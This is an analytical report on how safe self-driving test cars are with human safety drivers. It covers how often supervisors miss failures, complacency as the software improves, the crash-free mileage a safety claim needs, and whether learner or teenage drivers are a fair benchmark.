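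The table's rows for injuries and deaths agree well with other sources. RAND, a policy research institute, gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013, or one injured person per 1.3 million miles. That fits the table's one injury crash per 2 million miles if each crash injures about one and a half people. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites an official figure of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, or one per 84 million. The figures for dents are harder to check because many people never report dents.

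The last column compares unlike things, because a simulated contact is any touch, however light. Two of Google's 13 contacts were with traffic cones, and in Waymo's 2019 data 16 of the 29 simulated contacts were too gentle for anyone to expect an injury. If only one in three of Google's contacts would have been serious enough to report to the police, the right D for that row is about 98,000 miles, and the safety driver could miss almost 20% of failures. The table has no percentages for deaths because very few contacts at city speeds would kill anyone, and 13 contacts are too few to estimate how many.

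The calculation can also be too optimistic if it ignores severity. Safety drivers may be most likely to miss the failures that do the most harm, such as when a fast-moving car doesn't slow for a queue of traffic. A driver who catches 98% of all failures might catch only 80% of those. Ideally, a company would calculate D and m separately for each level of severity, but it would soon have too few events for reliable estimates.

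Even without these problems, D could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 61,000 miles because of chance alone, so the largest acceptable m for police-reported crashes is between 4% and 12%.

### Adding the other crashes

Because T and U add to the risk, the safety driver can miss fewer failures. Suppose the safety driver misses 5% of failures, which would be good enough if m / D were the whole risk. Suppose also that the driver takes over every 210 miles, that one takeover in 10,000 causes a crash, and that once per million miles somebody hits the car in a way that nobody in it could prevent. Waymo's 2019 cars must have left self-driving mode at least about once every 210 miles. The crash rates for takeovers and unpreventable collisions are illustrative.

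| Cause | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Missed failures (5% of one per 32,600 miles) | 1.5 |
| Takeovers (one in 10,000, with one every 210 miles) | 0.5 |
| Crashes neither could avoid | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 |

This amounts to one crash per 330,000 miles, which is worse than Templeton's figure of one per 500,000 for ordinary drivers. To match that rate, the safety driver could miss only about 1.7% of failures, instead of the 6.5% that the simple model allows. Leaving out U would be unfair to ordinary drivers, because their crash rates include crashes in which other people run into them.

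T matters more when takeovers are frequent. If safety drivers take over every 13 miles and one in 10,000 takeovers causes a crash, takeovers alone would cause one crash per 130,000 miles. A company with very immature software therefore needs safety drivers who take over gently as well as readily.

### Why miles between takeovers are not D

The 13 miles often quoted for Uber was its target distance between interventions in Arizona, which its cars were struggling to meet, according to 12 News, a Phoenix television station citing the New York Times. Morris (2017) reported from leaked documents that a year earlier, Uber's drivers were taking over every 0.8 miles, but that figure included every disengagement, even for misread lane markings.

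If D really were 13 miles, a safety driver could miss only one in about 38,000 failures and still match the rate of police-reported crashes. Nobody is that reliable, but Uber's drivers did not need to be, because most of their takeovers probably did not prevent a crash.

An email by Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, gives a better indication of Uber's risk. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) recounts that Miller warned managers days before the Tempe crash that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". This rate covers the car and safety driver together, so we can compare it with the rate for ordinary drivers without knowing D or m. Templeton's figure for small dents is one per 100,000 miles, so Uber's cars were hitting things nearly seven times as often. The Uber figure comes from one insider's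 leaked email, though Miller was in a good position to know.

We can also roughly estimate D from the email. If the safety drivers missed between 1% and 10% of would-be crashes, and all the collisions came from failures they missed, the cars alone would have hit something every 150 to 1,500 miles. Miller blamed the operators' behaviour as well as the technology, so some collisions may have had other causes, and D may have been longer. Either way, D was probably well above 13 miles.

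### The valley of degraded supervision

So far m has been fixed. Koopman and Osyk argue that it depends on D, because supervisors pay less attention to a car they rarely see fail. They divide a car's development into five regions.

At first the car fails dangerously every few seconds or minutes. The supervisor should stop the test, and a car like this should not be on a public road. At the next stage, the car still fails fairly often but behaves well most of the time. The supervisor expects another failure soon and tends to stay alert, so the main risks are clumsy corrections and, eventually, tiredness.

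In the middle region, the car fails infrequently enough that the supervisor may lose focus and react late or wrongly, but still often enough to be dangerous. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision" and consider it perhaps the most difficult stage of road testing. Beyond it, the car fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures, so even a fairly disengaged person can respond to the alert in time. In the last region, the car is thought to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case it does. The supervisor's performance is hard to measure there because there is almost nothing to respond to.

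In this model, a valley appears when m grows by a larger factor than D. If D grows tenfold and m only doubles, the car and safety driver together become five times safer. If m instead grows twentyfold, they become twice as dangerous, even though the software has improved. The invented figures below illustrate both cases.

| Car alone crashes every | m, attentive drivers | Pair crashes every | m, complacent drivers | Pair crashes every |
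|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 miles | 0.2% | 1 million miles | 0.3% | 670,000 miles |
| 20,000 miles | 1% | 2 million miles | 10% | 200,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 4% | 2.5 million miles | 40% | 250,000 miles |
| 1 million miles | 20% | 5 million miles | 80% | 1.25 million miles |

With complacent safety drivers, the pair is safer than an ordinary driver early and late in the car's development, but not in between. This middle period has to end if the car keeps improving, because m, the share of failures the safety driver misses, cannot exceed 100%. Once the car alone crashes less than once per 500,000 miles, the pair would match ordinary drivers on missed failures even if the safety driver missed every one.

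Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical too. One is for a car that is easier to supervise and the other for a car that is harder to supervise, and only the second dips below the safety of a conventional car. The curves show how a valley could arise, but not whether any real fleet has been in one or at what failure rate it would begin. Templeton had suggested much the same a year earlier in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, which described a possible "valley of danger". He gave cruise control as an example of a system that keeps its driver awake because it needs correcting every few miles.

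If the valley exists, a developer should not relax supervision just because its software has improved. Koopman and Osyk recommend stricter supervision as the car moves from immature to moderately mature, until the car alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver.

### Evidence on attention and rare failures

Psychologists have good evidence that people miss things more often when they are rare. Airport screeners and doctors reading scans do this, and Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found the same with road hazards. They analysed experiments in which licensed drivers watched video clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Participants missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when 4% of the clips contained a hazard as when 50% did.

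The participants also needed a scene to look more dangerous before they would call it a hazard. If safety drivers respond the same way, their threshold for intervening would rise as failures become rarer, even if the company's instruction stays the same. A driver could sincerely follow a rule to act on any doubt but intervene less often because they have fewer doubts.

But this effect is too small to create a valley. The hazards became about 12 times rarer, while the share that people missed doubled or perhaps tripled, so a car and driver that followed this pattern would be at least four times safer. The experiment is not conclusive, because people judging a stream of short clips have no time to get bored or to start trusting a machine. In a separate part of the study with hazards in 10% and 1% of clips, the difference for the most dangerous hazards was not statistically significant.

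People also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants took 0.28 seconds on average to respond to a hazard when every clip contained one, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. A warning accompanied the hazard in both cases. The figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. At 40 mph, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra time.

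The estimate of m is much higher for Volvo's test-track drivers, who had seen no failure in 30 minutes. About 28% of them hit the object, and with that miss share a car would need a D of 140,000 miles to match ordinary drivers on police-reported crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues note that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, where the car failed every few minutes, drivers did not take over in 15% of events. The two experiments differ too much to place on one curve, but they suggest that m can be high even when failures are common.

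In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a simulated Level 3 car, which allowed them to watch videos until it asked them to take over. When the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, they watched the road more at once, but they stopped as soon as it drove properly again. Their trust fell immediately and then fully recovered. Unlike safety drivers, these people were allowed to look away, but the result suggests that one failure does little to keep people attentive afterwards. This also counts against relying on an occasional refresher course with staged faults.

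The length of a shift also matters. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists long periods on the task among the causes of falling vigilance, along with too little stimulation and a low rate of critical events. So m can rise during an afternoon while D stays the same. A UK government evidence review found that people pay less attention with Level 2 driver assistance than when they drive themselves.

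The best counter-evidence is *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025), a field study of a driver-assistance system that monitored its drivers. Over 14 months and 354,768 miles with the system on, drivers responded quickly to its alerts and showed no sign of getting used to them. This supports Koopman and Osyk's view that good failure detection can lead out of the valley. The result is encouraging for failures that trigger an alert, but it provides little evidence about silent ones.

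None of these people were safety drivers, but Waymo's 2019 figures allow a rough estimate for a working fleet. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In 14 of the actual ones another vehicle hit the car from behind, which a safety driver can do little about. Excluding those, safety drivers failed to prevent four of 33 contacts, so m was about 12%. Adding the two real collisions that the paper counts as simulated would raise m to 18%, though some of these contacts may also have been unavoidable. D for the 33 contacts was about 185,000 miles, so car and driver together had only one unprevented contact per 1.5 million miles, or one per million with those two included. An m that would have been dangerous in Google's 2015 cars was tolerable in these, though the counts are small.

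### Do the car and the driver err independently?

Multiplying a failure rate by an average miss share is accurate only if the safety driver is as likely to be attentive when the car fails as at any other time. Templeton thinks the car's errors and the safety driver's should be "reasonably independent", but he adds that safety drivers may be more diligent in complex situations, where the car is more likely to fail, and that they become complacent as the car improves.

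The second qualification is about the valley, where the average m rises over months. Even if it stayed constant, errors could still coincide within a single drive, and this can make a large difference. Suppose a safety driver is inattentive 5% of the time and misses every failure then, but misses only 1% at other times. With D at 32,600 miles, the result depends on when the car fails:

- If failures are equally likely at all times, m is about 6% and the pair crashes every 550,000 miles.
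- If they are three times as likely while the driver is inattentive, m is 14.5% and the pair crashes every 225,000 miles.
- If they are a third as likely while the driver is inattentive, m is 2.7% and the pair crashes every 1.2 million miles.

An average measure of attention, such as the share of time a driver looks at the road, would be the same in all three cases.

Several things make the car and the safety driver less likely to make errors at the same time. People and software get things wrong for different reasons. Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman in Tempe, but anyone looking at her would have seen a person crossing the road. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so some scenes that are hardest for a person are easy for the car. People also watch more carefully when driving looks risky. In one of Ebinger and colleagues' drives, with heavy rain, poor visibility and a car that sometimes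 drifted towards the lane marking, participants monitored more and took over more often than in sunshine.

Other factors make the car and the driver more likely to fail at the same time. A pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both the driver and the sensors. Darkness slows a driver's response and makes detection harder for cameras. Probably the most important link, which Koopman describes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, is that people learn what the car does badly and watch for that. If the car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, he doubts that anyone will be ready when it drives through the next one.

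On this view, m varies by kind of failure and is highest for the kinds the car almost never has. Suppose 90% of the failures in Google's cars were familiar and the safety driver missed 2% of them, while the other 10% were surprises and he missed half. Overall m would be 6.8%, but nearly three-quarters of the crashes would come from the surprises. More practice with the familiar failures would hardly help. A software update could also create surprises by breaking something drivers had learned to trust.

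A second person in the car may also miss the same failures as the driver. If the driver misses 6% of failures and the colleague misses half of those, the crew misses 3%. But if both trust the car after watching it behave well for months, or are talking to each other, the colleague will miss more than half and the crew will miss more than 3%.

A company could test whether the driver's attention is independent of the car's failures instead of assuming it. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that combines sensor data from the driver and the car into a measure of the driver's attention. Comparing that measure just before the car's failures with its average over the whole shift would show whether drivers tend to be less attentive at those moments. The comparison should include failures the driver missed, which engineers can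 look for in the recordings.

### How many crash-free miles a claim needs

A company can avoid these assumptions by counting the actual crashes of cars with safety drivers in them. This takes a lot of driving. If the true crash rate is r per mile and crashes happen at random, the probability of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when r × n is 3. After n crash-free miles, a company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that

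**r < 3 / n**

It takes 1.5 million crash-free miles to show that the rate is below one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Thirty cars each driving 200 miles a day would need 250 days. The requirement is 6 million miles for injury crashes and 240 million for deaths. If the 50,000 miles that California requires before driverless testing were crash-free, they would show only that the rate is below about one crash per 17,000 miles.

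A single crash raises the mileage required for police-reported crashes from 1.5 million to about 2.4 million, and two crashes raise it to about 3.1 million. A car and safety driver that together crash once per million miles are twice as safe as Templeton's ordinary driver, but have only a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million miles without a crash. So a company that fails this test early may still be safe, and the public has no quick way to find out.

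The miles also have to come from similar software, roads and safety drivers. Developers change their software constantly, and adding up miles from several versions is reasonable only if the newer versions are at least as safe when tested with a safety driver. This common assumption fails in the valley, where the car and safety driver together become less safe as the software improves. Last year's crash-free miles would then make this year's fleet look safer than it is.

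Estimating D and m separately takes much less time than the road test. Engineers can get D from replays, and trainers can estimate m by staging faults on a closed course. If D is 32,600 miles, a fleet's drivers would have to catch 46 staged faults in a row to show that they miss fewer than 6.5%. If D is really 19,000 miles, they would have to catch 79. Trainers could run that many in a few days, whereas the road test takes most of a year. But this method works only if safety drivers miss real failures no more often than staged ones, which is doubtful.

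## Why novice drivers serve as the comparison, and the objections

A company that has estimated how often its car crashes with a safety driver supervising still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* approaches this question by considering teenage drivers. Society lets unskilled and often reckless teenagers onto public roads because nobody has found another way to turn them into mature drivers. They begin in a car park but soon have to practise in real traffic, at first with an adult beside them. Then they pass a test that Templeton calls ridiculously simple and drive alone, these days with some restrictions.

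Prototype cars progress much as learner drivers do, moving from test tracks to public roads with the safety driver acting as the driving instructor, who often has a second brake pedal. Templeton remembers swerving as a learner when another car seemed to pass within inches, and his instructor braking for him.

He thinks test cars have an advantage over teenagers because a correction to the software improves every car in the fleet, "as if sending one teen to driving school taught their whole cohort". But he also mentions differences that weaken the comparison. Developers have billions to spend rather than thousands, so they can afford safer methods where these exist. People also learn fast and start out much better than software at perception and decision-making, though software is more diligent.

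Templeton uses teenage drivers to justify tolerating some risk, but he wants the car and safety driver together to do "decently" better than the ordinary driver's crash rate. He writes that a test project that only matched the ordinary rate would endanger the public about as much as pizza delivery, which doesn't have the goal of saving lives.

### Has anyone adopted the novice standard?

The comparison with novice drivers is an argument for tolerating road tests. No developer, regulator or researcher appears to have adopted "no more risk than a student driver" or "no more risk than a teenager" as a stated aim or test criterion, though a short search could have missed one.

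Some experts compare self-driving cars to teenage drivers as a warning. In *When It Comes to Safety, Autonomous Cars Are Still "Teen Drivers"* (*Scientific American*, early 2017), Nidhi Kalra of RAND complained that the industry talked as though it were about to produce the safest driver on the road, when the reality was "more like putting a teenage driver on the road". She did expect the cars to improve quickly. Alain Kornhauser, a transport engineer at Princeton, thought the risk was worth taking if it helped the cars learn faster, since 38,300 people had died on US roads in 2015. Neither proposed a teenager's crash rate as a limit.

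The published targets refer to human drivers in general, and they mostly concern cars without a safety driver. Aurora has promised to keep safety drivers in its vehicles until its technology is "safer than a human driver". In 2017, a German government ethics commission held that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). These targets don't specify how dangerous a car may be while someone is supervising it, which is the question the novice comparison is supposed to answer.

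### Learners, new drivers and average drivers

The comparison could be with a learner accompanied by an instructor, a newly licensed teenager driving alone, or the average driver. Each would require something different from a test programme.

A learner with an instructor is the closest match to a self-driving car with a safety driver, because in both cases a skilled person corrects an unskilled driver. The company would have to show that its car and safety driver crash no more often than learners with an adult beside them, which is a demanding standard because supervised learners rarely crash. It would also have to copy what makes lessons safe, by starting on quiet roads, keeping sessions short, and moving to harder roads only when the car has improved.

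Newly licensed teenagers drive with nobody to correct their mistakes, so they are the loosest benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that they have three times as many police-reported crashes as ordinary drivers, or six per million miles instead of two. In the earlier example based on Google's 2015 cars, takeovers caused 0.5 crashes per million miles and another 1.0 were unavoidable. The safety driver could then miss about 15% of failures, compared with 1.7% under the ordinary-driver benchmark. Tripling the permitted crash rate allows almost nine times as many missed failures because the other crashes equal three-quarters of the ordinary driver's crash rate. The company could also show sooner that it meets the benchmark, after 500,000 crash-free miles instead of 1.5 million.

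To meet Templeton's benchmark, the ordinary driver, a company needs either very reliable safety drivers or fairly mature software. But the average includes drunk, distracted and teenage drivers, on every kind of road. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A company that tested on easy roads and compared itself with the average for all roads could gain more from that choice than from comparing itself with teenagers instead of ordinary drivers.

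In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), researcher Feng Guo says that companies choose safe environments for early deployments, so a fair comparison with human drivers has to put the cars in the situations those drivers commonly face.

The biggest risk is that people switch between the three benchmarks without noticing. A company could reassure the public by comparing its cars to a learner beside a careful instructor, and then measure the cars against a teenager driving alone.

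### Bystanders did not agree to the test

Pedestrians who cross in front of a test car never agreed to take part in the experiment. The usual reply is that they never agreed to share the road with teenage drivers or delivery drivers either. Society accepts those risks on their behalf through licensing laws, and it can do the same for test cars.

The strength of this reply depends on the rules. California sets conditions for safety drivers and their employers, but Arizona had hardly any rules when the Uber car killed a pedestrian there. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog called the state "a wild west" in Automotive Testing Technology International a few months later. Local people may also have little say. Koopman (2023) told a US House committee that states had made matters worse by overriding local regulation.

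Novice drivers also differ from test cars in who benefits. Most adults were once novice drivers or depend on people who were, but someone hurt by a prototype today may never ride in a robotaxi. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and consider it ethically controversial. They also ask whether companies should test in historically disadvantaged areas, where injured residents may receive less compensation.

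These objections do not rule out testing, since public works and new medicines also impose risks now for later benefits. But the objections do mean that testing is justified only under public rules that the people at risk can influence, even if the crash rate is favourable.

### Companies could afford safer methods

A teenager has no safer way to become an experienced driver than by practicing on public roads, but a developer can reduce the risk of testing by hiring a second person, installing eye-tracking cameras or doing more work on a test track. The developer will also own the product if the tests succeed. Koopman testified that companies had significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users.

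Templeton largely accepts this. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, he writes that spending money to reduce risk is prudent when it does not slow development. On this view, a company whose cars are already safer than novice drivers should still take precautions it can afford.

British regulators often ask whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would prevent. This test fits the objection better than any comparison with other drivers does.

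Templeton cites an official estimate that US road crashes cost society $871 billion a year, or 29 cents a mile. If a second person in the car costs $40 an hour and the car averages 25 mph, that person adds $1.60 a mile. If they halved the harm from a car and driver that together were as safe as an ordinary driver, the saving would be about 15 cents a mile. The saving would cover the second wage only if the car and driver were about 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary driver.

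A strict comparison of costs and harms would often reject a second person in the car, though it would probably favour cameras, which are much cheaper per mile. But this comparison doesn't account for the fact that the company saves the wage while someone else gets hurt, or for what a death costs the company. Uber tried to save money on safety drivers and then had to suspend all its testing.

### A fleet drives far more than a learner

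A learner might drive 1,000 miles before the licence test. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, as far as 6,100 such learners combined. Over that distance, there would be about 12 police-reported crashes at the ordinary driver's rate and about 37 at three times that rate. A test fleet with the same risk per mile as a learner can therefore cause much more harm in total, because it drives much farther.

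A pedestrian crossing the road faces the same risk from a test car as from any other car with the same crash rate, however many miles the rest of the fleet drives. New learners will also keep arriving every year, while each test programme is supposed to end with a safer car. Risk per mile is therefore a reasonable basis for comparison, provided the company also estimates the total number of crashes and can say what it expects to learn from the driving.

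But the cars in a fleet share mistakes as well as lessons. One learner's misjudgement at a junction has no effect on how other learners drive, whereas a software update that causes the same misjudgement will affect every car that has it. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. In a test fleet, safety drivers would prevent some of these crashes.

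Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The streets could become much more dangerous, although no single car would have an identifiable defect. Young drivers are a manageable risk today because they are a small share of traffic, they mature within a few years, and other drivers often compensate for their mistakes. Test fleets are also a small share of traffic, so this argument is much stronger against releasing driverless cars that drive like novices than against testing them with safety drivers.

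### Instructing is easier than supervising a good car

Templeton concedes that a safety driver's job is harder than an instructor's because it lasts so long. A driving lesson usually ends after an hour or two, and a learner who brakes late every few minutes keeps the instructor alert. The instructor can also ask whether the learner has seen a cyclist. A safety driver working alone usually can't tell whether the car has detected one until the car responds or fails to.

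The safety driver sits at the wheel with all the controls, while an instructor may have only a brake and a parent in the passenger seat usually has no pedals. The comparison with an instructor is fairest for immature software, which makes mistakes often enough to hold the safety driver's attention, and it becomes misleading as failures become rare.

Templeton also compares safety drivers to airline pilots, who supervise automatic flight for long periods with good results. He adds that pilots have plenty of time to fix a problem, except at landing. A safety driver approaching stopped traffic at 40 mph may have less than two seconds, so the pilots' record is weak evidence that safety drivers will catch the most difficult failures.

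### A licence presumes maturity

A 12-year-old who handles a car perfectly still can't get a driving licence or, in the United States, even a learner's permit. The law requires a minimum age as well as skill, because driving also takes the judgement to recognise that something is wrong and slow down before it becomes dangerous. Software can pass a test of skill without having that judgement.

This objection is weak against supervised testing, because the safety driver supplies the judgement. It is stronger against letting a driverless car qualify by passing a driving test. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing autonomous vehicles, has called for a national driving test for such cars, according to Fortune (2024). He presents it as a minimum standard of competence, which seems sensible. But a pass would not show that the car was as safe as a 16-year-old who had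 passed the ordinary test, because examiners can assume a good deal about a human driver that they cannot assume about a car.

Teenagers also mature fairly predictably, whereas software improves only when engineers improve it, and an update can make it worse. If society tolerates novice drivers because it expects them to get better, a company that compares its cars to novice drivers should have to show that the cars are getting better. A falling rate of simulated contacts on similar roads would be reasonable evidence.

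### The same average can mean more risk to pedestrians

Pedestrians made up 7,522 of roughly 40,000 deaths on US roads in 2022, or about 19%. If a test programme had the same total death rate as ordinary drivers, but half the people it killed were pedestrians, then pedestrians would die at more than two and a half times the usual rate despite the identical total. This could easily happen, because test cars tend to be modern vehicles that protect their occupants well, and many drive on city streets with many pedestrians.

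Koopman gives a more extreme example, in which self-driving cars cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He stresses that he does not expect this to happen. He argues that hardly anyone would accept it, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

A company can answer this objection by comparing the risk to pedestrians separately, on similar streets. It could report simulated contacts with pedestrians and cyclists separately, and stage more of its safety drivers' practice failures around them. Counting deaths would not work, because the company would need to drive well over a billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that it matched ordinary drivers.

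### Delay also costs lives

People who object to testing usually assume that caution does no harm. Templeton disputes this in his essay on utilitarian maths. In his example, human drivers kill 12,500 people a year over a trillion miles, while mature self-driving cars, with one death per 500 million miles, would kill 2,000. Replacing the human drivers would save 10,500 lives a year. He expects self-driving cars to spread exponentially until they reach most of the market, so starting a year later would delay that point by about a year and lose the lives that would have been saved in that year.

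He then imagines very reckless testing that causes one death per million miles, about 80 times the rate for human drivers. In a hundred million miles, this testing would kill 100 people. On his figures, mature self-driving cars would save that many lives in about three and a half days, so even this programme would save more lives than it took if it brought the technology forward by a week.

Templeton does not recommend it, and he lists several reasons why the calculation cannot settle the question. The first is that nobody may ever build a car much safer than a human driver, in which case the deaths would have achieved nothing. If the chance of success were 10%, the break-even point in his example would rise from three and a half days to about five weeks. DeKort told Autocar Professional that the methods most developers use will never save most of the lives they hope to save. Koopman and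 Widen also ask how much to discount a benefit that may arrive many years later, or not at all.

Public reaction to those 100 deaths could also delay the industry, and by Templeton's own figures a one-month delay would lead to about 900 more deaths. Most people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to prevent a death. Templeton compares this to drug approval, where society accepts deaths from delay to avoid causing deaths by releasing harmful drugs.

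Even if his numbers are right, they support testing on public roads much more than they support testing with poor safety drivers. Good safety drivers cost money but barely slow development, and Templeton thinks they probably speed it up by collecting data on the car's mistakes. He thinks that Waymo was probably not aggressive enough and that Uber was not prudent enough. A developer who wants to save lives by moving quickly should therefore drive more supervised miles, and has no reason to accept a novice's crash rate if better supervision would lower it.

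### Standards that do not depend on novices

Koopman would replace the single comparison with several conditions, all of which a self-driving car must meet:

- a crash record no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles
- defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to a recall
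- obedience to road rules, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence
- conformity with the industry's safety standards
- no increase in the harm from transport as a whole

A company could not make up for failing one condition by doing very well on another, so fewer passenger deaths would not excuse running red lights.

A prototype can't meet all of these conditions alone, since it is on the road partly to reveal its defects, but the car and safety driver together can meet most of them. If the software starts to drive through a red light and the safety driver stops it, nobody has broken the law. Conformity with standards is probably the easiest condition for an outsider to check. Koopman and Widen wrote in 2024 that none of the companies then in operation publicly claimed to follow J3018. Argo AI, which an independent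 assessor had found to conform, had already closed.

Koopman and Widen also point out that courts judge the particular crash, regardless of the driver's average record. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk and hits someone. Likewise, even if a test programme is safer than teenage drivers, both the company and the person at the wheel should have to answer for each negligent crash. They describe the Uber safety driver as an example of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failures. A good average could make it easier for a company to shift blame in this way, by presenting a crash as one employee's lapse in an otherwise safe programme.

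Britain holds self-driving vehicles to a stricter standard than either the novice or the average driver. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, following recommendations from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The government's safety principles under the Act must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard excludes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones, whose inclusion would make it easier for companies to meet.

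The Act applies this standard to vehicles that the government authorises to drive themselves, not to prototypes with a safety driver. It would be hard to meet during testing. Suppose careful and competent drivers have 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, a quarter fewer than the average driver. In the example based on Google's cars, takeovers and unavoidable collisions account for that many, so the car would meet the standard only if the safety driver caught every failure. A more attentive safety driver would not be enough, so the company would have to make its takeovers gentler or improve its software.

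## How often learners and newly licensed drivers crash

Teenagers have about eight times as many crashes and near-crashes in their first three months of driving alone as in the previous three months, when an adult had to sit beside them. A company's promise to be as safe as a student driver is therefore much stronger than a promise to be as safe as a teenage driver. Estimating the difference requires both police reports, which cover the whole country but miss minor crashes, and cameras in volunteers' cars, which record nearly everything but cover few people.

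### Crash rates by age and severity

The most detailed national rates come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). It divides the number of drivers of each age in US police-reported crashes in 2014 and 2015 by the miles that age group drove, estimated from a national survey.

The figures for minor crashes come from *Crash rates over time among younger and older drivers* (Simons-Morton, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), which used recordings from 854 volunteers whose cars carried cameras and motion sensors for up to two years. A crash was any jolt above a set force in which the car touched something or left the road. The table gives both sets of results as crashes per million miles. The ages in the "any contact" column differ slightly and are in brackets.

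| Driver's age | Any contact | Police-reported | With an injury | With a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 83 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 0.038 |
| 18–19 | 43 (18–20) | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.025 |
| 20–24 | 35 (21–25) | 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.022 |
| 30–59 | 19 (35–55) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.012 |

Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash four to four and a half times as often as middle-aged adults, and have about three times as many fatal crashes. Every age group has about six contacts for each police-reported crash. The two columns come from different samples and years, so the similar ratios may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that unreported crashes do little to distort comparisons between ages.

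These police-reported rates are higher than Templeton's figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, or two per million. The AAA Foundation's data average about 3.7 per million across all ages, or one per 270,000 miles. The most likely reason for the difference is that the foundation counts drivers, so a collision between two cars adds two to its total, while Templeton's figure seems to count it once. A self-driving company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so 3.7 per million is the fairer comparison, and Templeton's figure holds test cars to a stricter standard than ordinary drivers meet.

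Mileage is the weakest part of all these rates. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) takes its mileage from a federal travel survey instead. Its *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026) gives 7.5 drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles at ages 16 to 19 in 2022, and 1.9 at ages 30 to 59. The AAA Foundation's 2014–2015 data work out at 2.8 and 1.2 for the same age groups. Teenagers did have more fatal crashes in 2022, but most of the gap between the two teenage rates comes from the mileage estimates. The foundation's rates imply that teenagers drove about 99 billion miles a year, whereas the federal survey puts the figure at 43 billion.

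Even the federal survey gives unsteady results. According to *Young Drivers*, a page from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the rate for ages 16 to 19 was 4.8 in 2016–17. It rose by more than half in about six years, while the number of teenagers in fatal crashes rose by only about 6%. *Teenagers*, an IIHS overview by Weast, puts the police-reported crash rate at ages 16 to 19 at more than four times the rate for everyone older. The foundation's data put it at about 2.6 times, so the foundation's figures for teenagers are probably at the low end.

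### Filming the same teenagers before and after the licence

National crash rates by age do not distinguish 16-year-olds driving with a parent from those driving alone. Pnina Gershon and colleagues (2018) could compare the two because they followed the same teenagers through both stages. They recorded the driving of 90 teenagers in Virginia continuously, with cameras and sensors in the family car, from the learner's permit through the first year of driving alone. They also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads and in similar conditions.

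The researchers defined a crash as physical contact between the car and another object, and a near-crash as an event that required a last-moment manoeuvre to avoid one. *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, a press release from NICHD, the US child-health institute that led the study, reports that teenagers with a permit had crashes and near-crashes at about the same rate as adults. In their first three months of driving alone, the rate was eight times that of the previous three months, and hard braking, rapid acceleration and sharp turns were four times as common. The crash and near-crash rate did not fall during the first year. Rapaport reported for Physician's Weekly that it was more than six times the adults' rate over that year.

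Adding near-crashes gives researchers enough events to compare, but near-crashes harm nobody. *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk* (Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) reports actual crashes for the same group. The 90 learners drove an average of 1,259 miles each and had nine crashes in total, about 79 per million miles. The 82 who went on to drive alone averaged 4,638 miles each and had 49 crashes, about 129 per million miles.

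That is an increase of only 1.6 times, but the 49 include only crashes that damaged property or were serious enough to report to the police, while the nine appear to include contact of any kind. The real increase must be larger, though we can't tell from these counts by how much. Nine crashes is also so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 36 and 151 per million miles.

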